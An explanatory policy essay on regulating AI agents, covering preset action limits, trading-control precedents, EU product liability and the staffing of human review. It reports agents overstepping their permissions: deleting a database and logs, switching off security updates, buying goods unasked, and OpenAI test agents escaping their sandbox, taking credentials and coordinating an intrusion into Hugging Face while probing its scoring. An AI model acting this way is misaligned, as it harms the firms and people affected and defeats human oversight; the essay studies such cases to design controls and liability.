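On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the American cyber security agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The agencies are more cautious than Singapore. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests checking whether a repetitive task could be dropped before handing it to an agent.

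In one of its invented examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. Its permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs, which means no one can review them afterwards. The agencies therefore recommend keeping logs where agents can't alter them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

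The agencies also recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it, and limiting how fast it can use resources. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that misclassified a deletion as harmless would also classify it as not needing approval.

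Restricted credentials and an approval step for deletions are also the two precautions that might have saved PocketOS's database.

The retailer's case is harder to classify. The agencies tell organisations to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Cancelling one kettle order is minor, so the retailer would probably let the agent do it alone. Cancelling 4,000 is serious, but the agent cancels them one at a time, so each cancellation would still be classed as minor. Only a limit on the number of actions over time would catch the problem.

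The agencies still recommend human approval. After an incident involving unintended behavior by an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals in August to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring agents' actions. This is realistic if people use agents for as few tasks as the agencies would like. Businesses already use them for much more, and the guidance doesn't require them to stop.

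### China's documents on agents

China issued its own policy on agents a week after the joint guidance. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry published it together. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this was the first time China had systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right.

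The document promotes agents as much as it restrains them. It makes safety and reliability "bottom-line requirements", in a translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, and calls for tools that can detect, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. It mainly sets goals for research and industry, but it also supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Those standards could eventually turn preset limits into legal duties, which Singapore's framework does not do.

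China's national committee for cyber security standards has been more specific. Its AI safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for highly autonomous systems, Bengio and colleagues report. Stock exchanges have used the term "circuit breaker" since the 1980s for a halt in trading after a steep fall in prices. Share trading is where regulators have the longest experience of software that acts faster than people can check.

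### The Knight Capital failure

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, described the causes in an order the following year.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on that function. When the market opened, customers' orders carrying the signal reached the missed server and switched the old function back on.

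The old function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function, which therefore kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

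That is nearly 90,000 trades a minute, at an average cost of more than $10 million. No one could have approved the trades individually. Knight did have people watching, but nobody acted on the 97 emails mentioning the error that its systems sent to staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts. Once the trouble began, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused incoming orders to start the old function on those servers too.

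Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. The limit might have helped, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure, so orders kept going out after the account exceeded the limit. A case like this makes it easy to understand why IMDA prefers limits that software enforces.

### What trading rules require

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, often called the Market Access Rule, had applied since 2011 to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under it.

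The rule requires a broker's systems to check each order before it reaches the market. They must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. The broker chooses the thresholds, but the systems must be reasonably designed and under its direct control. It must review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

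The EU's rules are more detailed. The rules come from Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, and a technical regulation that has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must cap the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must test an algorithm before using it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. During trading, staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

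The EU control most relevant to agents limits repetition. After an algorithm has carried out the same strategy a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. People choose the number and decide whether to restart the algorithm, but it stops even if nobody has noticed a problem.

These rules have reduced the damage from mistakes without eliminating them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it, but their limits were too loose to stop the other $189 billion. That part went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had also been shown hundreds of warnings in a pop-up window, but was able to dismiss it without reading them all, and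 the warnings stopped none of the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Every share order has a price and a quantity, so a broker can add up the value of its orders and compare the total with its limit. An AI agent's actions have no common unit to add up. An agent may send an email, change an address and delete a file within a minute, and the damage depends on what the email said, whose address it was and whether anyone had a copy of the file.

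The same number of actions can also be harmful in one case and helpful in another. Suppose the retailer discovers that a kettle is a fire risk and asks the agent to cancel 300 orders for it before the warehouse sends them out. A limit on cancellations would stop the agent partway, and the remaining customers would receive dangerous kettles. A price limit on a share order can be wrong too, but a broker can compare the order with the current market price. The retailer's system has no similar figure for judging a cancellation.

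Counting does not help when a single action causes the harm, as happened at PocketOS. Those cases require access limits and approvals.

Trading firms can also send every order through one set of controls. An agent with a browser and several business tools may have other ways to get the same result. If the order system blocked a cancellation, the retailer's agent might refund the customer instead or change the quantity to zero. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that is supposed to keep a system running and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. A conventional trading algorithm does not look for ways around its limits, but OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, which was itself a preset limit on where they could act, before they broke into Hugging Face. A business therefore has to test whether the limits work in ordinary use and whether its agent can get around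 them.

The retailer also has less reason than Knight to limit its losses, which strengthens the case for binding rules. The money Knight lost was its own, yet it hadn't connected its $2 million limit to an automatic control. When the retailer's agent cancels orders, customers bear the first loss, and most of them will never sue. If self-interest was not enough for Knight, voluntary guidance is unlikely to be enough for every retailer.

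The comparison works best for actions that a business can count or value, such as payments, refunds, cancellations and deletions. For advice, negotiations and decisions about people, a rule can restrict an agent's access and require it to ask for approval, but no simple number measures the harm.

### Preset limits for the cancelled orders

Cancellations are countable, so the retailer could write quite precise limits into its order system:

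1. The agent may cancel an order worth up to £300. Larger cancellations wait for a person.
2. After 50 cancellations in any ten minutes, the system blocks further cancellations and calls the duty manager.
3. After 200 cancellations in one night, the system does the same.
4. Only the duty manager can lift a block, after checking a sample of the cancelled orders.
5. A full refund or a change of quantity to zero counts as a cancellation.
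6. The agent has no access to the settings that contain these rules.

At the original rate of about 67 wrong cancellations a minute, the ten-minute limit would have stopped the agent after 45 seconds. Fifty customers would have lost £50 each, or £2,500 in total.

A slower fault would not trigger that limit. If the agent wrongly cancelled four orders a minute, it would make only 40 cancellations in ten minutes, but over an eight-hour night it would cancel 1,920 orders and cost customers £96,000. The table compares the two faults under different limits.

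| Limit | 67 wrong cancellations a minute for one hour | 4 wrong cancellations a minute for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 orders, £200,000 | 1,920 orders, £96,000 |
| At most 100 an hour, continuing automatically the next hour | 100 orders, £5,000 | 800 orders, £40,000 |
| Block after 50 in ten minutes | 50 orders, £2,500 | 1,920 orders, £96,000 |
| Block after 50 in ten minutes or 200 in a night | 50 orders, £2,500 | 200 orders, £10,000 |

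The hourly limit works badly against the slow fault because the agent starts again every hour without anyone checking. The EU's trading rule avoids this by requiring a person to restart the system, but the protection depends on how careful that person is. A duty manager who lifts the block without looking for the fault lets the agent cancel another 50 orders. Three such restarts would bring the total to 200 orders and £10,000, at which point the nightly limit would block the agent again.

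The figures also assume that each customer loses £50, but the limits cap only the number of customers affected. If the 50 cancelled orders were for goods that had since sold out everywhere and cost £150 more to replace, the loss would be £7,500.

The retailer could tighten the ten-minute limit to 15 cancellations, which would reduce the loss from the fast fault to £750. But if the shop sometimes has 20 genuine cancellations in ten minutes, the agent would often stop for no good reason, and the duty manager would soon get used to lifting the block without checking. The right limit depends on how many genuine cancellations the shop's records show, and it will probably need to be higher after Christmas.

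A delay might protect customers better than a lower limit. The order system could hold every overnight cancellation until 8 a.m., keep the goods in the warehouse and tell the customer nothing until then. A manager who arrived to find 4,000 cancellations waiting would know something was wrong and could discard them all. Customers who really wanted to cancel would get confirmation a few hours later, which most would not mind. Railway could have protected PocketOS similarly by keeping a deleted storage volume for a few days before erasing it.

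## The case for liability on AI developers

People who want developers to pay for more of the harm point first to developers' greater knowledge of the model and control over it. A retailer can limit the damage its agent does, but it can't repair the model inside the agent. It didn't choose the training data, it usually can't examine how the model works, and it may never learn why the agent cancelled good orders one night. The developer can study the fault, retrain the model and send the correction to every shop that uses it.

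In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without asking him. Fowler had logged it into his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. As Haykel points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), OpenAI had built in safeguards against this kind of purchase, and they failed. OpenAI could have tested those safeguards with thousands of trial purchases before release, but Fowler had no way to test them.

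Developers also tend to write the contracts. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on agents and liability, argues that businesses using AI often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than their suppliers. A kettle shop can't negotiate with a large AI developer. If the standard terms leave every loss with the shop, fixing the fault that caused a loss doesn't reduce what the developer pays in compensation.

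One objection to developer liability is that developers don't control what their customers let an agent do. PocketOS's backups, for example, were on the same volume as its data. A developer that had to pay for every loss would also pay for other companies' carelessness, and would charge its careful customers more to cover it. Few proposals would make developers liable for every loss. The EU's new law makes them liable without proof of carelessness, but only for certain kinds of harm.

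### How the EU's Product Liability Directive works

The new law replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. A hypothetical case shows how a claim would proceed. A woman in Lyon asks her personal agent to free space on her laptop. The agent deletes twelve years of family photographs, then empties the online backup, and she pays a specialist €900 to recover some of them.

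Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product, so her agent is a product. The preamble mentions AI systems specifically, and the rule applies whether the software runs on her laptop or on the supplier's servers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave away the agent would owe her nothing under these rules.

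She then needs to identify a company to sue. The Directive makes the manufacturer liable, and a company counts as the manufacturer if it developed the agent, had someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. A phone company that puts its logo on another firm's agent is therefore as liable as if it had built the agent itself. The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the manufacturer included the component or agreed to its inclusion. A language model inside an agent should qualify as a component, either as software or as a "related service", meaning a digital service the product needs in order to work. If the model was defective, the woman could claim the whole €900 from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's developer, and the two companies would have to settle their shares between themselves.

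If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This helps because many developers are American, but when someone subscribes directly to an agent from California, there may be no importer. A business can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then selling it or putting it into service.

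Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. A court must consider how the supplier presented the agent, how people could foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning after release, and how it works with other products. An agent advertised for tidying personal files would probably fail this test if it deleted the only copies of those files. Releasing a better version later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

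The woman may have no evidence except an empty folder. Under Article 9, once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when a log runs to thousands of lines. The Belgian government has acknowledged that these duties go beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

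Normally she must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier by requiring the court to presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it should.
- She shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

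Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In very technical cases, if she still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The safety-rule presumption could give the AI Act's oversight duties more force. From December 2027, if people had no working way to stop a high-risk agent, an injured person could use the breach of those duties to establish a defect.

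The company has several defences. It can show that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but that defence fails if the defect lies in software, an update or a missing safety update within the company's control. A supplier that hosts its agent and updates it every few weeks can therefore seldom use this defence. The company can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. After the incidents of 2026, no developer can credibly claim that nobody knew agents sometimes delete things, though it might claim that nobody knew about a particular flaw. Member states can exclude this second defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it.

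Article 15 stops a company from limiting its liability to the injured person by contract, so the supplier's terms of service don't protect it. The supplier also can't pay her less because a third party contributed to the damage. Her own fault can reduce the award, so it could matter whether she had switched off the approval step. She has three years to sue from the time she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, with a general cut-off ten years after the product reached the market.

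If she wins, she recovers the €900. Whether she gets anything for the photographs' sentimental value depends on national law.

### Which countries and products it covers

All 27 member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's count in late summer suggested many would miss the deadline.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
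| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in their parliaments and were heading for adoption in the autumn.

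When a country is late in implementing a directive, claimants have a problem, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to claim against the state for the delay. The woman in Lyon might well face this problem, since France had only reached the stage of a working group and consultations.

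The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market, or enter service, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a product under the new ones. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Giving a chat assistant the power to delete files might qualify, so many agents now on sale could come under the new rules within a few updates.

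### The cancelled orders fall outside it

If the retailer and its 4,000 customers were in the EU, and each customer had lost €50, the Directive would not compensate the customers. It covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. Paying €50 more for a kettle is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property, and the preamble expressly excludes such losses from the Directive.

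The retailer also has no claim under the Directive after compensating its customers. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and the retailer is a company with a purely financial loss. The Directive lets someone take over an injured person's claim, as an insurer often does after paying out, but the customers never had a claim for the retailer to take over. The retailer can't claim for its damaged order records either, because it used them for business. A claim by PocketOS would fail for the same reasons, even though the company lost a whole database.

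The customer could bring a claim if one of the 4,000 orders had been for medical supplies and the customer had ended up in hospital. The Directive covers financial losses that follow from personal injury, such as lost wages. The customer would still have to prove that the agent lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, which is hard to do for software that handles shop orders.

The Directive would not cover Fowler's eggs either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. This gap is large because most mistakes by an agent that shops, pays and handles orders will cost money without damaging anything.

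Lawmakers excluded purely financial losses because they can affect far more people than physical damage usually does. One faulty agent could interrupt thousands of businesses, whose customers and suppliers would lose money in turn. Companies can also divide financial risks between themselves by contract, though this argument is weaker for a small retailer that had to accept the model company's standard terms. The Directive does not affect contract claims, so the retailer's customers can still sue the retailer, which can recover from the model company whatever those terms allow.

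### What the withdrawn directive would have added

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault. Both companies and consumers could have used it to claim for any loss that national law compensated. It would not have made anyone strictly liable.

The proposal would have helped claimants in two main ways. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and they would have presumed a causal link under certain conditions. Suppose the retailer proved that the model company had carelessly skipped a legally required test, that the omission had probably influenced the agent's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the loss. The court would then have presumed that the missing test led to the wrong cancellations, without making the retailer show how. For systems that were not high-risk,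 which would usually include a customer-service agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

Even this would not have guaranteed the retailer its money. The proposal would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating many new ones, and it left in place national rules on which losses can be compensated. German law, for example, generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness outside a contract.

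The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI liability rules, citing a lack of agreement, and fault-based claims over AI were left to national law, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of a "Wild West", while three political groups on the consumer affairs committee supported the withdrawal. In December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

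### The renewed argument in Brussels

The intrusions of summer 2026 revived the question. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

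In the debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, took a firmer line at a summit in Dublin that month, repeatedly arguing that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. She can point to powers that the Commission's AI Office has held since 2 August. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to companies that build general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, as Mätzler explains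 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The EU AI Office sent requests to several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the questions concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and now wanted to know about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

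Lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Office can go when a model is still in testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the AI Act is product legislation, whose powers centre on placing products on the market. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the office has the powers but lacks the staff and political support to use them.

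The companies' critics have a point about compensation, even if Virkkunen is right that the AI Act lets her investigate. Regulators can uncover a developer's carelessness through an information request and punish it with a fine, but neither covers a victim's costs for replacing passwords and hiring forensic specialists. Soares reports that Benifei made much the same point in an October interview with Jahangir, adding that victims still struggle to prove fault and cause when a system makes its own decisions.

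The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and its systems are for professional use. A developer can also avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to defend itself by saying it did not want its model to escape, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent the escape. His question explains why van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing. Without one, Hugging Face would have to sue for negligence under national law or bring a similar claim.

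### Strict liability for the most dangerous systems

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is the wrong test for the most advanced systems. Under negligence, a claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so a developer may take every known precaution and still release a model it can't reliably control. Courts rarely ask whether the company should have waited or spent another year on research. Under strict liability, the company would pay for harm that its precautions didn't prevent, which would give it a reason to delay release or do more research.

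American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Weil wants them to treat the training and release of advanced AI the same way. Renee Henson has proposed a similar extension, as Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents*. In Europe, a study published by the European Parliament in July 2025 found both the Product Liability Directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate and recommended a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

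Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to deter a developer that would be bankrupt anyway. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company has been risking such a disaster.

To see how this works, take a developer whose shortcut creates a one in 100 chance of an accident costing $1 million, and a one in a million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $1 million (0.000001 × $1 trillion). To make the developer face that cost through the smaller accident, which happens only once in 100 times, a court would have to add $100 million in punitive damages:

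$1 million ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of event Weil has in mind, because the damage was modest compared with what the same agents might have done elsewhere. But his method requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were one in 100 million, the right sum would be $1 million. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Here they would be 100 times the compensation, so legislators would probably have to change the law before courts could use his method.

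The proposal would do little for the kettle customers. An agent that handles shop orders is far less dangerous than explosives, and strict liability for dangerous activities generally covers physical harm rather than financial losses like theirs.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Britain has already moved responsibility for driving from the user to the developer in the case of self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. The company that obtained the car's authorisation, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible instead, and regulators can penalise it if the car falls short of the required standard. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car gives enough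 warning.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of an accident that a car caused while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault was in a sensor or a software update.

Interface's paper proposes the same approach for AI agents. It sorts them into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels, liability would start to shift to developers at the next two, and developers would bear a larger share at the highest. The reasoning is that people shouldn't be liable for what a system does if they can't control it.

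This fits a shopper with a personal agent quite well. Like the person in the car, the shopper chooses the goal but has little influence over how the agent reaches it. It fits a retailer less well, because the retailer decides what its agent may access and whether to cap its cancellations. The 2024 Act makes a similar distinction by requiring a car that travels with nobody in charge on board to have a licensed operator, which has its own duties to oversee the journey. The retailer is like that operator, and would share responsibility with the developer.

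Cars are also easier to judge than agents. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and an official body has to authorise each type of car beforehand. No authority has approved a general-purpose agent for selling goods, hiring staff and writing code, and it isn't clear what human standard an authority would use. Most of the Act is untested in practice, since in 2025 the government was aiming to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

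### Herbosch's smaller changes

Maarten Herbosch, who thinks AI calls for targeted changes to tort law, accepts much of the case for holding developers liable. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he writes that developers are generally best placed to prevent harm because they choose the training data, design and safeguards. He disagrees that this requires a new legal regime, because most manufacturers are in the same position.

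He also wants users to remain liable for risks they understand. He sees little sense in holding only the developer accountable when a doctor knows an AI tool's error rate and treats a patient on its advice alone. Doing so might lead developers to withhold useful but imperfect tools. He would hold users responsible to the extent that they can make an informed choice, so a hospital would bear more responsibility than a passenger in a driverless car. Developers would have to warn users about the risks, though he admits that a warning can't easily convey how a very complex system might fail.

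Among other changes, Herbosch would treat bad training data like a manufacturing defect, for which American law holds the maker strictly liable, however careful it was. Courts would normally treat bad data as a design defect, for which the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Since so much of an AI agent's behaviour comes from its training, the change could cover many cases, and the boundary between bad data and a merely imperfect model would produce a lot of disputes.

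He borrows another change from medical negligence. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only sometimes, nobody can know whether it would have saved the patient, so some courts award a share of the loss equal to the probability that it would. If better testing would have given a careless model company a 30 per cent chance of preventing the retailer's $200,000 loss, the company would owe $60,000. Under the usual rule it would owe nothing, because the loss would more likely than not have happened anyway.

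Even modest changes would help claimants in the United States. California's AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Haykel notes that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, which keeps it outside product liability. Herbosch's plan depends on judges abandoning that view, which could take years.

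### Immunity in exchange for openness

Some Americans would protect developers who meet certain conditions from lawsuits. Haykel describes the general bargain as immunity in exchange for accepting outside audits or publishing information about the company's systems. Lawsuits can make companies secretive, because anything they admit may become evidence against them. A company with immunity might report a fault while there was still time to correct it.

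Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a version of this in June 2025. Her bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documents describing the model's capabilities, limits and instructions. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. The bill resembles Herbosch's example of the doctor, who can read the documents and has a professional duty to judge the advice.

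The bill would not cover the retailer, because it is not a professional of that kind. A wider immunity that did cover the retailer would move the cost without reducing it. In the Californian version of the cancelled orders, a jury assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the model company, which made its share $60,000. If that company were immune, the $60,000 would fall on the retailer or its customers, none of whom can retrain the model.

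The exchange is worth more to the public if the conditions prevent harm. An independent audit that found the agent's tendency to cancel good orders, followed by a correction before the shop used the agent, would help customers more than a successful lawsuit. Publishing a document that warns of occasional errors would help them much less, because they would probably never read it and the retailer might have signed up for the agent anyway.

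## Whether people can keep up with the number of actions

The case for preset limits, and part of the case for making developers pay, depends on the claim that agents act too fast for people to approve each action. After roundtables in London and Edinburgh, Britain's DRCF wrote, "Agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed". Some agents do act too fast, and a law that required people to review each of their actions would be impossible to follow. Other agents are slow enough for such review, and a short calculation is usually enough to tell which kind an agent is.

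### How many reviewers an agent needs

Let r be the number of actions that reach the reviewers each minute, and t the number of minutes one check takes. To keep pace, a business needs at least N reviewers on duty, where

N ≥ r × t

In the example of the 4,000 cancelled orders, r is about 67. If each check takes 30 seconds, the retailer needs 34 reviewers. On an ordinary night with 20 cancellations an hour, one reviewer would be busy for ten minutes of each hour.

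If every cancellation has to wait for approval, the agent cannot act faster than its reviewers, however few there are. A single reviewer who carelessly approved everything would let through 120 cancellations in the hour, costing customers £6,000 instead of £200,000, and the other 3,880 would still be waiting. Slow review causes delays, including for customers who did want to cancel. The danger is that a business gets tired of the delays and switches the approvals off, or has them granted automatically after a few minutes.

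The formula gives a minimum, and a business that hires exactly that many people may have long queues. Actions arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't save the idle time from a quiet spell to use in a rush. For one reviewer, if actions arrive at random and checks vary widely in length, the standard formula for the average wait before a check begins is

wait = t × load ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of the reviewer's time that the checks take up. With 30-second checks, the wait grows like this:

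| Reviewer's load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | About 50 minutes |

Keeping a reviewer busy 99 per cent of the time instead of 90 gets a tenth more work done but makes the wait eleven times as long. Large teams have shorter waits at the same load, because somebody is usually about to finish a check. The retailer's 34 reviewers would be busy 98 per cent of the time, but the average wait would be only about 40 seconds.

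### The Hugging Face intrusion at one minute a check

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions, an average of 2.7 a minute, so three reviewers could have kept up if each check took a minute. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Reviewing that day's average of 5.3 actions a minute would have needed six people. At the average rate for the whole attack, each action would have waited about three minutes with three reviewers, or about 20 seconds with four. Keeping three to six reviewers on duty at all times would take nine to eighteen people a day in eight-hour shifts, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

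But this estimate assumes somebody had already picked out the actions that mattered. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly ten a minute, so checking them would have taken another ten people.

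Reviewers at OpenAI could not have known in advance which 700 agents to check, so they would have had to check them all. If *a* agents run in parallel, each takes *r* actions a minute, and each check takes *t* minutes, the number of reviewers needed is N ≥ a × r × t. If 10,000 agents were running at once and each took one action a minute, one-minute checks would have needed 10,000 reviewers. None of these agents would have been working especially fast, and the 700 attackers averaged only about 25 recovered actions each against Hugging Face over the whole attack.

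Each check would also probably take longer than one minute. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Reading a public dataset is ordinary for an agent, so a reviewer would have had to know that this agent was not supposed to have internet access, and then work out what it would do with other people's credentials.

Even the experts who studied the attack afterwards disagreed about its purpose. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, whereas Greenblatt concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. He and two colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse its log, which would have taken one person about seven weeks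 to read at one action a minute, 40 hours a week.

The table shows how many reviewers each case needs as the check gets longer.

| Stream of actions | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, average | 2 | 3 | 14 | 41 |
| Hugging Face, busiest day | 3 | 6 | 27 | 80 |
| Cancelled orders | 34 | 67 | 334 | 1,000 |

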